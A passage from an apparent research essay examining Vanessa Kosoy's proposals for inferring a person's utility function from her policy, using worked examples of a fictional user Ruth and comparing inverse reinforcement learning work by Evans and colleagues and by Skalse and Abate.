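"Win at chess" earns 90 bits because no policy shorter than that wins as often as Ruth does. The other ten bits of her policy describe habits that don't help her, such as a fondness for one opening. "Lose at chess" earns almost nothing, because somebody who always makes the first legal move loses more often than she does, and that rule is very short. The three useless pairs correspond to the goals of following the policy, wanting nothing and avoiding the policy, and none of them scores above zero. (The 90 assumes a complexity measure that charges for computing time, unlike the one in the current ADAM.)

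The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong's approach requires a pair that reproduces the entire policy, so "she wants to win" must come with a planner that makes every one of Ruth's blunders. If that planner takes 85 bits, the pair takes 105, which is no better than the useless pairs at a little over 100. Kosoy's score gives a goal bits for the part of Ruth's play that is hard to match, and the rest of her policy, including the blunders, can stay unexplained.

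PreDCA used a similar rule that gives every candidate a weight instead of choosing the best. It builds on g, the measure from Kosoy and Appel's 2021 article, which counts how rarely a random policy does as well as the one under test:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π by U) = 2^(g − K(U)),

where π′ is the random policy and we calculate g for the goal U. If g gives the same numbers as in the table, "win at chess" gets 2⁷⁰ times the weight of "follow exactly this policy", or about 10²¹ times. A closer rival, such as "win at chess without losing the queen", might earn 91 bits and cost 24. Its score would be 67, so it would get an eighth of the weight of "win at chess", and the AI would have to take it seriously.

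The denominator in the formula is a choice about what should count as evidence for a goal. It doesn't come from a model of how someone with goal U behaves, even though the formula looks like Bayes' rule with a simplicity prior.

The rule also works only if the random policies are drawn from the right distribution. Suppose Ruth's 100-bit policy covers 1,000 situations with two possible moves in each, and we generate random policies by tossing a coin for each move. Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches hers everywhere. The goal "follow exactly this policy" then scores 900, which is 1,000 bits for the match minus 100 bits for the goal's complexity, and it may well outscore "win at chess". One reader of the PreDCA proposal worried about this result. If the random policies are instead drawn from Kosoy and Appel's simplicity prior, the contrived goal gets only about 100 bits for the match, and its score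 falls to about zero.

### A refutation or an extra assumption

Kosoy's rule is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem holds for an AI that will consider any planner, and her rule excludes most planners in advance. Under her rule, a policy is evidence for a goal only if simpler policies would serve that goal less well, so the AI never considers that a person might reliably defeat her own purposes. We exclude such people because of what we think it means to want something, not because Ruth's policy requires it, so the exclusion is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense.

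But Kosoy's assumption is much weaker than one might have feared. It doesn't include a list of human biases or any examples of human values, and it would apply unchanged to a dog or another AI. Mindermann and Armstrong hoped for something like this when they wrote that minimal assumptions, with enough data, might be sufficient. So if Kosoy's rule is a good one, she is right that the AI could infer Ruth's utility function from Ruth's policy alone.

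It is harder to say whether the rule is a good one. It beats the degenerate answers, but many other rules would too. Suppose Ruth stays up late playing chess and is tired at work every Monday. The score will be higher for either "she values the games more than the sleep" or "she values the sleep and keeps making the same mistake", depending on which goal accounts for more bits after subtracting the goal's complexity. Ruth and her friends might disagree with the result. If Mindermann and Armstrong are right that our judgements of rationality contain a great deal of arbitrary detail, a short formula can't agree with all of them. The formula might still do better than those judgements, but we would need some other way to tell.

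### How far the policy fixes the goal

Even under Kosoy's rule, several utility functions may share the highest score. She first considers the most favourable case, where the score is infinite and the policy π* is exactly what AIXI would do for some computable utility function. She asks whether AIXI could follow the same policy for a very different utility function.

She expected some differences to remain, since a small change to a few rewards may be too small to alter any decision. She conjectured in 2023 that the functions would nevertheless agree in the long run. To make this exact, she calls two utility functions u and v locally equivalent if, for every infinite history x, there are a neighbourhood V of x and numbers α > 0 and β such that

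u(y) = α · v(y) + β for every history y in V.

We can take a neighbourhood of x to be all histories that share its first n steps, for some n. So once enough has happened, u and v differ only in their unit and zero point. The numbers α and β may vary, for example between histories that begin with rain and those that begin with sunshine. The conjecture was that if π* is AIXI's policy for both U₁ and U₂, then U₁ and U₂ are locally equivalent.

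A reader asked whether squaring a utility function would give a counterexample, since U and U² have their maximum in the same place. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because squaring changes expected values. For example, a certain utility of 0.5 is better than an even chance of 0 or 0.9, which averages 0.45. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.405, so an agent that maximised U² would choose the gamble.

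The reader also pointed out that changing the utility of a strange Go position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated and gave a simple counterexample. Suppose there is an action that π* never takes, and U₂ equals U₁ except that it is zero in every history containing that action. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't make the action more attractive, and π* remains optimal. But U₂ is constant after that action, whereas U₁ may still be higher for good outcomes than for bad ones.

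This matters for superimitation because the AI is supposed to do things that Ruth wouldn't. Suppose she would never hire a private detective to find her lost cousin, because she can't imagine that it would work. Her policy might be optimal under a utility function that assigns great value to finding him this way, and also under one that assigns it none. The AI may know a detective who would succeed, so it needs to know how much she values outcomes that her choices give no evidence about.

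Kosoy suggested several repairs, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note that other versions of the conjecture might be true. One could weaken the conclusion so that U₁ and U₂ need to agree only on histories that π* can produce. This would avoid the counterexample but leave out the histories that matter most to a superimitator.

One could instead set a stricter condition, for example that the policy be the unique best choice after every history, including histories it would never produce. The flat U₂ then fails, because every continuation is equally good under it. COSI treats Ruth as a program, so her policy does specify what she would do after hiring the detective. It is less clear how to extend this condition to an imperfect agent, because the score depends on the expected utility of her policy, and histories she never reaches contribute nothing to that expectation.

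Utility could instead depend only on observations, so that no utility function can refer directly to the unused action. That would exclude people who care about their own conduct, such as someone who wants to keep a promise even if nobody would find out she had broken it.

### When the user is imperfect

If a repaired conjecture is true, it will cover only users who are already optimal, and an AI can't pursue their goals any better than they do. Ruth can benefit from help because her score is finite. But Kosoy expects more or less perfect inference only as the score goes to infinity, and she warns that for any finite score, errors in the inferred function might cancel the gain from better optimisation.

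Suppose Ruth always chooses tea over coffee. The goal "win at chess" takes 20 bits to describe, and "win at chess and drink tea" takes 25. The five extra bits lower the longer goal's score, but the score also rises by about five bits because the simplest policy that achieves this goal equally well must include the rule to choose tea. Both goals score about 70, so we can't tell from the score whether Ruth likes tea or drinks it out of habit.

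This tie is probably harmless. If the AI gives both goals equal weight, it will serve tea, since one goal favors tea and the other is indifferent to it. The opposite goal, "win at chess and avoid tea", takes 25 bits to specify and gains no more bits than winning alone, so it scores about five bits lower. It is harder to infer how much Ruth likes tea. A utility function that values tea slightly and one that values it more than her marriage may make the same recommendation whenever tea is easy to get. Their recommendations differ when the AI finds a way to trade tea against her marriage, and if Ruth's policy handles such trades clumsily, it gives only weak evidence about how much of one she would give up for the other.

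When Kosoy proposed PreDCA, she suspected that an imperfect agent's utility function would be somewhat ambiguous, but that the AI could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by a risk-averse method. The two methods can lead to very different plans. Suppose the AI has two candidates for Ruth's utility function, A and B. One plan scores 10 under A and −40 under B, while a more modest plan scores 6 under A and 5 under B. An AI that arbitrarily settles on A will choose the first plan and may seriously harm Ruth. A risk-averse AI will choose the modest one. Risk aversion seems much safer because a strong optimiser looks for extreme plans, but it gives up some of the benefit that motivated superimitation.

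### Inferring beliefs and goals together

So far we have assumed that the AI is given Ruth's beliefs. In reality, it has to infer both her prior and her utility function from her policy, and some changes to her prior can be exactly offset by changes to her utility function, leaving the policy the same.

The umbrella example shows how. We can subtract ten from each of Ruth's scores without affecting her choices, which gives 0 for arriving dry without an umbrella, −2 for carrying an umbrella, and −10 for arriving soaked. Explanation A in the table combines these scores with her belief that there is a 30% chance of rain. Under explanation B, she thinks the chance is only 10% but cares three times as much about what happens when it rains.

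| Weather and choice | A: chance × score | B: chance × score | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain, no umbrella | 0.7 × 0 | 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| No rain, umbrella | 0.7 × (−2) | 0.9 × (−1.56) | −1.4 |
| Rain, umbrella | 0.3 × (−2) | 0.1 × (−6) | −0.6 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.3 × (−10) | 0.1 × (−30) | −3 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −2 and leaving it has −3 under both explanations. We can't distinguish A from B by observing any choice Ruth makes, because expected utility depends only on the products of probability and utility.

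Kosoy makes the same point in general. An environment ζ determines a measure ζ_pol on complete histories, which gives the probability of a history's observations if the agent takes the actions in it. Simplifying to a finite number of histories,

E_ζ,π[U] = Σ ζ_pol(h) · U(h),

where the sum covers the histories h that are consistent with π. Since U and ζ_pol appear only as a product, she suggests that the AI should try to recover the product, which she calls the utility measure.

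Whether the product is enough depends on whose beliefs the AI uses. Ruth's policy specifies what she would do after any weather forecast. If two explanations give the same product for every history, including those with forecasts, they imply the same choice after each forecast. So an AI that started from Ruth's prior and then learned more than she knows would not need to separate her beliefs from her values.

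An AI that starts from its own prior does need to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose it thinks the chance of rain is 10%. Under explanation A, leaving the umbrella now scores −1 and taking it −2, so she should leave it. Under explanation B, leaving it scores −3 and taking it −2, so she should take it. The five-step version of COSI has this problem because it combines the user's utility function with the AI's own prior. ADAM's complexity penalty helps somewhat. Explanation A uses the same score for the umbrella in both kinds of weather, so it is probably a few bits shorter than B, but a different choice of reference machine could easily change the lengths by that much.

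### What the function is about

In the simplest version of ADAM, a utility function scores sequences of the agent's own observations and actions. If the AI infers such a function for Ruth, it isn't obvious how to use it, because the AI's body and observations differ from hers.

Kosoy considers a version in which the AI has more actions and observations than Ruth, with a rule that translates them into hers. The AI would apply her utility function to its own translated experience. If Ruth enjoys walking by the river, this AI would try to receive the camera images of an enjoyable walk, which would not benefit Ruth. In another version, the AI acts alongside Ruth, sees everything she sees, and tries to give her the observations that her utility function scores highest. It could do so by showing her a convincing film of the life she wants. Philosophers call a device that does this an experience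 machine, and many people say they would refuse to be connected to one.

The function should therefore cover things that Ruth doesn't observe. We could still convert it into a function of her observations d by taking an average over what might be true:

U′(d) = E[U(x) | d],

where x includes the unobserved facts. Suppose Ruth gives money to a charity and gets a letter saying that it has cured 100 people of malaria. If she thinks there is an even chance that the letter is honest, and otherwise the charity cured nobody, the letter is worth 50 cures to her. Kosoy objects that this average mixes different possible universes. In the actual universe, the charity cured either 100 people or none, and a proof that the AI does well by U′ needn't imply that it does well by U there.

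FCR avoids the conversion because Ruth and the AI can have the same utility function over computations. Kosoy and Appel also let the function refer to the agent's own source code, because "I want to be happy" and "I want Alice to be happy" are different goals even when Alice is the speaker. When the AI adopts Ruth's function, it has to keep that reference pointing to her code instead of its own. If she wants chocolate, the AI should want her to have it, not want some for itself.

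Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are much like the goal of having diamonds, which needs a theory of physics. Most of what people value involves other people, so Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss function that uses a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. The AI would have to infer this theory too, and the theory is also ambiguous. Defining diamond by its hardness and appearance or by its molecular structure might pick out the same stones in our universe but different ones elsewhere. Similarly, Ruth's theory may define a friend by how he behaves or by what goes on in his mind. She has never met a perfect imitation of a friend, but an AI might be able to build one. Her program specifies how she would react to one if she knew what it was, so her policy contains some evidence about which definition is hers, but that evidence may not amount to enough bits to settle the question.

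### Cartesian users and FCR users

The AI must also decide what kind of reasoner to model Ruth as. Suppose somebody offers to scan her, destroy her body and run an exact copy of her in a pleasant simulated town, and she refuses. If the AI models her as an FCR agent, it assumes she believes that she would experience the town, since the simulation runs her program. It must then attribute her refusal to her values, such as a dislike of simulated towns. If the AI models her as a cartesian agent, she may refuse even if she loves the town, because she may believe that the copy would be somebody else and that she would be dead.

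Kosoy lists three combinations in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

| Model of the user | Kind of AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| FCR agent | FCR agent | People may not reason this way |
| Cartesian agent | FCR agent | Someone must translate the user's utility function |
| Cartesian agent | "Transcartesian" agent, which privileges the user's viewpoint | The framework is only a sketch |

The option in the top row is the most uniform, because the user and the AI have preferences of the same form. In 2023, its main drawback was the monotonicity principle, under which Ruth couldn't count any computation as bad. Kosoy has since noted that the conservative bridge transform seems to remove this requirement. It is still unclear whether people are even approximately FCR agents. Kosoy and Appel doubted it in 2021, pointing out that our ancestors had no need to be physicalists and that people took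 many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special.

FCR agents also prepare for the worst case, which changes what the AI infers. One forum participant noted that the utility function behind a given policy depends on how the agent makes decisions, so a function that produces good behaviour through worst-case reasoning can look strange to people. Suppose again that Ruth knows only that the chance of rain is between 0 and 30%, and that she has her original scores of 10, 8 and 0. If she reasons from the worst case, she takes her umbrella. An AI that assumes she uses the average, 15%, can explain this only if arriving soaked scores below about −3.3. It would overestimate how much she hates getting wet, and might keep her indoors on days when she would have enjoyed going out. An AI that attributes worst-case reasoning to somebody who uses averages would make the opposite mistake.

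With a cartesian user and an FCR agent as the AI, Ruth can keep her ordinary beliefs about herself, but the AI needs her utility function in FCR's terms. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 translation of a cartesian loss function L is

L_phys = min over h of max over d of L(d),

where h runs over the histories that the agent experiences and d over the complete lives that begin with h. If the world runs two copies of Ruth, one with a loss of 2 and the other with a loss of 9, the result is 2. If her life ends early, the formula assigns it the loss of its worst possible continuation. Kosoy acknowledged that an AI using this translation would not be fully aligned, because it would ignore the negative value that Ruth places on some computations. She thought the difference might be small, since the AI would have no strong incentive to run them.

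The conservative transform allows other translations, but somebody still has to choose one. A cartesian agent has a single history, so its utility function isn't defined for having two copies or for a copy that stops halfway. The AI can't infer the missing values from Ruth's behaviour if it models her as somebody who never considers such cases.

A transcartesian AI would avoid the translation by looking at the world from Ruth's position. Its hypotheses would describe what she observes and does, so it could use her utility function directly. Kosoy says she can see roughly how to formalise this with mathematics similar to FCR's, but in 2023 the idea was at a very early stage. It would also bring back part of the problem that FCR was meant to solve, because the AI would again measure simplicity from one observer's point of view, this time Ruth's. That is an improvement if the aim is to act on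 her beliefs, but a false hypothesis that looks simple from her viewpoint would presumably look simple to the AI too.

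## When the user is irrational

Kosoy's rule can leave Ruth's mistakes unexplained, which works well when they are random, like slips of the hand. But when her mistakes follow a pattern, the AI may interpret the pattern as something she wants.

### Four kinds of departure from utility maximisation

Random error causes the least trouble. Suppose Ruth picks up the wrong chess piece in one move out of fifty, and nothing about the position predicts when. A slightly simpler policy can now win as often as she does, so "win at chess" scores lower, perhaps 60 bits instead of 70. But random slips are an ineffective way to lose, so the score for "lose at chess" rises by almost nothing. The AI would still infer that she wants to win.

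A systematic bias pushes a user's choices in the same direction every time. Suppose Ruth always allows 20 minutes for a journey that takes 30, and arrives ten minutes late. A policy that allows 30 minutes is just as short and serves punctuality better, so her behaviour doesn't count as evidence that she wants to be punctual. The goal "arrive ten minutes late" gains about as many bits for explaining her behaviour as it takes to specify. The AI would therefore infer that she doesn't care about the time, or perhaps that she likes being late. It could still infer that she wants to be punctual if it supposed that she believes the journey takes 20 minutes. But she has made the journey hundreds of times, so this would have to be a belief that no evidence can change.

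Preferences can also change with time. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures her impatience. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 today, so she takes the $100. A month ahead, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so she prefers the $110. On the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting, which multiplies by the same factor for each day of delay, never produces such a reversal.

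Suppose a user plans to wait for a larger sum of money, then changes her mind when a smaller sum is available at once. A single utility function can fit both the plan and the change of mind, because it scores whole histories and can include a special clause for immediately available money. But each such clause makes the function's description longer. The AI can often explain her behavior equally well by treating one of her two attitudes as her preference and the other as an error, and it may not pick the preference she would choose.

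The last kind of irrationality is conflict between parts of one mind. If a part of Ruth that wants adventure and a part that wants security settle on fixed weights, say 60 to 40, the result is an ordinary utility function and the AI can infer the compromise. But suppose one part books a trip to the Andes every spring and the other cancels it every summer. Ruth pays the cancellation fee and gets no adventure, so her policy serves neither part well. The AI might attribute to her the wishes of whichever part is usually in charge. Or Ruth might register as two agents on the agency measure, in which case COSI counts two users and discards the hypothesis.

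### A smoker who plans to stop

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still get her values wrong. Suppose Ruth is that person. Smoking a cigarette has a value of 5 to her at the time and −12 three days later, when she goes running. As before, k = 1.

On Sunday she thinks about smoking a cigarette a week later. She values it at 5/8 − 12/11 ≈ −0.47, so she decides to stop and throws away the packet. When somebody offers her one on Wednesday, she values it at 5 − 12/4 = 2 and smokes it. Without discounting, she would value it at −7.

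We can read this behaviour in two ways. If Ruth values cigarettes and her Sunday resolutions are just a ritual, the assistant should keep a packet in the house. If she is a hyperbolic discounter and each cigarette does her more harm than good, it should help her stop.

Kosoy's rule gives a discouraging answer here. Suppose it takes 15 bits to describe how Ruth deals with cigarettes, with five for smoking when she can and ten for her attempts to stop, such as throwing packets away and walking home the long way to avoid the tobacconist. Adding this to the chess example gives the following invented numbers.

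| Candidate goal | Bits it earns | Bits it costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Win at chess and smoke | 94 | 25 | 69 |
| Win at chess, smoke and make these attempts to stop | 105 | 35 | 70 |
| Win at chess and don't smoke | 85 | 25 | 60 |

The goal that Ruth herself would name ranks last. A policy that refuses every cigarette is very short and serves this goal better than hers does, so it can lose a few games of chess and still do as well overall. Her attempts to stop don't count in the goal's favor, because somebody who simply refused wouldn't need them. With a gap of ten bits, the wish to stop gets about a thousandth of the weight of the top goals.

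The result depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. If the agent is a part of Ruth's brain that can't overrule a craving, then "always refuse" isn't one of its possible policies. Taking the long way home is then a clever way to avoid smoking, and it earns its bits. But ADAM has no rule for choosing between Ruth and a part of her brain.

### Why Kosoy keeps the utility function

People often object to Kosoy that humans have no utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls this "deeply unconvincing". She suspects that much of the behavioural economics research behind the objection doesn't replicate. Her main argument is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that they change their behaviour when they learn about a bias of their own, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore attributes irrationality to some combination of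 limited computing power or information, error terms that vanish in the limit that the theory studies, and noise or other effects from outside the person's cognitive algorithm. She doesn't think we should treat it as a fundamental fact about what people prefer.

This explains the late arrivals well. The AI has Ruth's whole policy, so it knows what she would do if somebody pointed out the habit. If she would then leave earlier, that is evidence that she wants to be punctual, but the evidence is weak if her prior makes such a conversation unlikely.

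The smoker fits less well, since she already knows about her weakness. Knowing about it leads her to take the long way home, but she still sometimes smokes. Even if willpower counts as a limited resource, Kosoy's category covers computing and information, and Ruth isn't obviously short of either when she lights up on Wednesday.

Kosoy also argues that alignment is inherently about values, because asking whether an AI is "safe" or "good" assumes that people have more or less well-defined values, and asking which AI to build assumes that people can choose according to them. She compares values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

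The comparison works when the ambiguity is too small to matter for the purpose. An uncertainty of a few metres in the sun's centre makes no practical difference to calculating the orbit of Mars, but the two readings of the smoker imply opposite actions. Kosoy is right that we can't discuss alignment without attributing some values to Ruth, but it doesn't follow that a single function can represent them, or that a formula applied to her policy would return that function.

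Kosoy says the framework may need an extension if a person consists of several coexisting agents or has a utility function that varies over time. Kosoy adds that the problem may also solve itself, because the agents might cooperate superrationally and so behave like a single one. For example, suppose Ruth, a smoker, treats Wednesday's decision as settling what she will do every day for a fortnight. By Wednesday's discounting, one cigarette is worth 2 but fourteen daily cigarettes are worth about −3, so she refuses. However, a smoker who reasoned this way would already have stopped, and the AI has to interpret the policy of a smoker who hasn't.

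Kosoy's rule is to start with the simplest model, here a person as one agent, and to go beyond it only when it is well understood and clearly inadequate. She thinks researchers should try to settle the matter by developing the theory, comparing it with cognitive science and seeing what it implies about the puzzling cases, rather than by philosophical argument alone. She treats the theorems that derive expected utility from a few axioms as evidence for expected utility rather than proof, and asks critics for a better alternative or a very concrete problem that nobody can solve without one.

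This is a reasonable order for the research. The simple model isn't well understood yet, since it is still unclear how far even a perfect agent's policy determines its utility function. But the smoker looks like the kind of concrete problem Kosoy asks for, and someone should solve it before an AI acts on a utility function inferred from a real person.

### No unique function, or the wrong kind of function

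Some critics hold that people lack a unique utility function, so the mathematics describes something that doesn't exist. COSI could still work if a mild version of this objection is true. If ten functions fit Ruth equally well and all lead to similar plans, the AI can serve her without knowing which is right. The objection matters when the functions lead to different plans. A more precise formula won't help then, because it would only choose between them in a way that has nothing to do with Ruth.

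De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a different complaint. He accepts that a machine can infer values, but argues that a simple utility function hides how they depend on one another. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. She values being vaccinated only because she values not having the flu. A utility function can record that she prefers being vaccinated, and by how much, but not why. He proposes computing the value of an outcome o as

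V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and each Impact term is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. If Miriam scores having the flu at −100 and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her, all of it borrowed from not having the flu.

A program that learned only "Miriam likes being vaccinated" would keep vaccinating her after the flu had died out. It would also miss what else her choice implies. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody values. An AI that knew how values depend on one another could make the same kind of inference about events that have never happened.

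His criticism is strongest against programs that assign a reward to each state of the world and don't model the person's beliefs. ADAM's explanations include beliefs as well as a utility function. A goal of avoiding the flu plus a belief that vaccines work takes few bits to describe and also explains why Miriam washes her hands, so it should score higher than a taste for vaccination. COSI could therefore keep a single utility function for ultimate goals and derive the person's other goals from it and her beliefs. But this requires the AI to separate beliefs from values, and the policy determines only their product.

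De Font-Reaulx ends with another smoker, who smokes only because she falsely believes that it hardly affects her health, and asks whether an AI should help her smoke. Under COSI, the answer is fairly clear if the inference goes well. The AI would serve her utility function using what it knows about tobacco, so it would steer her away from cigarettes. Better information would not change Ruth's case, since she already knows the risks.

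### Inferring the bias together with the goal

Evans and colleagues handled such cases by making the bias part of what their program infers. The program describes a person by her beliefs, her utility function, her type, her discount strength k and a noise parameter α. The type determines whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she foresees her own changes of mind. She chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

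exp(α · EU[a]),

so she acts at random if α is 0, and comes closer to always choosing the best action as α grows. The program begins with uniform priors over bounded ranges of these quantities and updates on the person's actions by Bayes' rule.

In the main example, Alice and Beth walk across a small grid of streets to find lunch, and both set out preferring a vegetarian café. Alice takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. She is "naive", because she expected to want the same thing at the shop door as at the start. Beth, who is "sophisticated", foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. A model with fixed preferences has to treat Alice's path as noise, because she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop if she had wanted a doughnut all along.

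Evans and colleagues then compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, they told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. One group saw Alice's path and another saw Beth's. People rated four explanations for the path from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

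In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing the earlier trips or knowing whether the walker had accurate beliefs. This time, false beliefs and ordinary preferences came up more often than temptation. The program's three leading kinds of explanation matched people's, but this is a modest success because the only remaining category was a catch-all.

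The experiment closest to Ruth's case had 50 participants. They saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and reach the café on one, by Beth's long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A version without changing preferences inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to explain the long route as noise. The example shows that the option someone chooses most often needn't be the one she values most. It is weaker evidence about how people judge such cases, because the 54% has a reported margin of error of seven points, which includes an even split. Evans and colleagues also say that the field needs a better standard than agreement with human judges.

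Later work supports the general approach but also shows its drawbacks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021) that tried many models of bias from psychology. The study found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduced them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data instead, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

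Two papers let the assumed degree of rationality vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns AI systems trained on people's judgements of responses. It adjusts the assumed rationality for each response, because giving less weight to every judgement made in a biased situation also discards those of people who avoided the bias. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) infers one reward function from two sets of demonstrations, a person's initial ones and later ones that the robot requests about particular features. It gives each set its own rationality parameters, since people don't pay equal attention to every feature. Both methods require designers to know roughly where people go wrong, whereas Kosoy's rule contains no such knowledge.

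### How small errors spread

Any model of how people choose will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much this matters. In their set-up, Ruth has a true reward function and some way of turning it into a policy. The AI knows her entire policy but assumes she produced it in a different way, so it may infer the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the true and inferred reward functions rank all policies in the same order; at 1, they rank them in opposite orders; and at about 0.5, they are unrelated.

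If Ruth's mistakes follow an exponential formula like the one above, the AI can be wrong about the noise parameter by any amount and still infer the correct ranking.

If the AI is wrong about the user's discount rate, even slightly, the error can be 0.5 or more in any environment where actions make a difference. Suppose Ruth can go straight home or stop at a friend's house on the way, and the AI assumes that she multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. Starting from a reward function that fits her behaviour, we could add 900 for reaching the friend's house and subtract 1,000 for going on from there. Under the AI's assumption, these changes cancel out, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so both functions seem to fit her behaviour equally well. But if Ruth's real factor is 0.91, the changes are worth 900 − 910 = −10 to her. Larger numbers would make this gap as wide as we like.

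Errors about what Ruth expects her actions to do are just as serious. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 3 for landing right and 0 for each diagonal averages 1, as does a reward of −3 for landing right and 3 for each diagonal. If the signs are reversed for steps to the left, both reward functions lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If steps didn't slip, the first would favour going right and the second going left.

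Skalse and Abate also prove that if similar reward functions always lead to similar policies, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can almost reverse the inferred ranking. In the simplest case, a nearly indifferent person takes the left of two apples 50.1% of the time, but the AI records 49.9% and infers that she prefers the right one. The result still holds if we exclude nearly indifferent people by requiring every reward function to have a certain size. But all these theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. They suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded.

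Problems can arise even when the AI's model of the user is correct. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, assumes that the AI has the right model of a hyperbolic discounter. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30, each one step after the last. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person joins but doesn't exercise, a sophisticated one never joins, and a "resolute" one, who keeps to her original plan, joins and exercises.

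Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment of limited length, the person's complete policy leaves her rewards too ambiguous to determine what she would do under a different discount function. The exception is when the two functions treat the first step of delay in the same way. So an AI that tried to do what Ruth would choose without her impatience might be unable to work out what that is. The theorem doesn't rule out the more modest aim of helping her keep to her own plans, because that leaves her discount function unchanged.

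### What applies to a method that scores whole policies

These theorems don't apply directly to Kosoy's rule, because they assume that a reward function leads to one particular policy. Her rule allows two people with the same goal to differ in how well they pursue it. The reasons behind the theorems may still apply.

Skalse and Abate's AI faces ambiguity even when given the user's whole policy, but that policy covers only one environment. Ruth's program also specifies what she would do in others, such as a town without a tobacconist, or if a doctor offered her a pill against craving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that behaviour in sufficiently different environments lets an AI apply what it has learned to a new one, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. COSI should therefore face less ambiguity about a hyperbolic discounter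 than Skalse and Abate's AI does, though it would still need the right account of how she chooses.

The problem with discount rates mostly disappears because Kosoy's utility functions score complete histories, so the AI has no separate discount rate to get wrong. If two sets of rewards differ only by amounts that cancel at Ruth's real rate, they give every history the same score, so COSI treats them as the same utility function. This holds only if her discounting is consistent over time. A hyperbolic discounter has no single score for a history, because her ranking of histories depends on when she makes it.

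The slippery grid remains a problem because COSI has to infer both Ruth's utility function and her beliefs about what her actions do, and a mistake about her beliefs can reverse the inferred preference. Each hypothesis contains an exact program for Ruth, so small errors in the policy matter less within a single hypothesis. But the AI's evidence will fit many slightly different programs, and some of them may imply opposite preferences about the apples. If the AI put all its hypothetical users on a common scale, a weak preference might count as much as a strong one.

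Random error is still fairly harmless, though Kosoy's rule may extract less information from it than Evans and colleagues' program does. Under the exponential formula, people make a mistake more often when it matters less to them, so the frequency of Ruth's mistakes shows how strongly she feels. Kosoy's rule doesn't count a pattern in her mistakes as evidence.

Her simplicity penalty helps against contrived reward functions. Adding 900 at the friend's house and subtracting 1,000 afterwards might take 20 bits to describe and explain nothing, so the penalty would reduce the function's weight by a factor of about a million. The penalty doesn't help with the smoker, because "she likes cigarettes" and "she wants to stop" are equally short.

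To model Ruth, one could follow Evans and colleagues by adding hyperbolic discounting to the explanation of her behavior and counting the bits needed to describe it. The AI would then compare her only with policies available to someone who has the same weakness, so "always refuse" would no longer count against her, and taking the long way home would count in her favor. Somebody would still have to decide whether the AI should serve her preferences on Sunday or those on Wednesday. Hyperbolic discounting takes only a few bits to describe, but a full list of human biases might take more bits than it saves, and each new kind of planner restores some of the freedom that lets every reward function fit her behavior.

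## When the user and the AI have limited computing power

Suppose Ruth loses a game of chess because she misses a threat to her queen four moves away. She wanted to win, and she could see every piece on the board. A player with unlimited computing power would have found the threat by checking every continuation, but Ruth had time to check only a few dozen.

She nearly always misses threats more than three moves deep. An AI that ignores her limits might treat this pattern of mistakes as something she wants, as it did with her late arrivals, and infer that she enjoys short exchanges and doesn't mind losing in the end. The AI's own limits cause a separate problem, because COSI defines the AI's goal using quantities that no computer can calculate.

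### An internal computer

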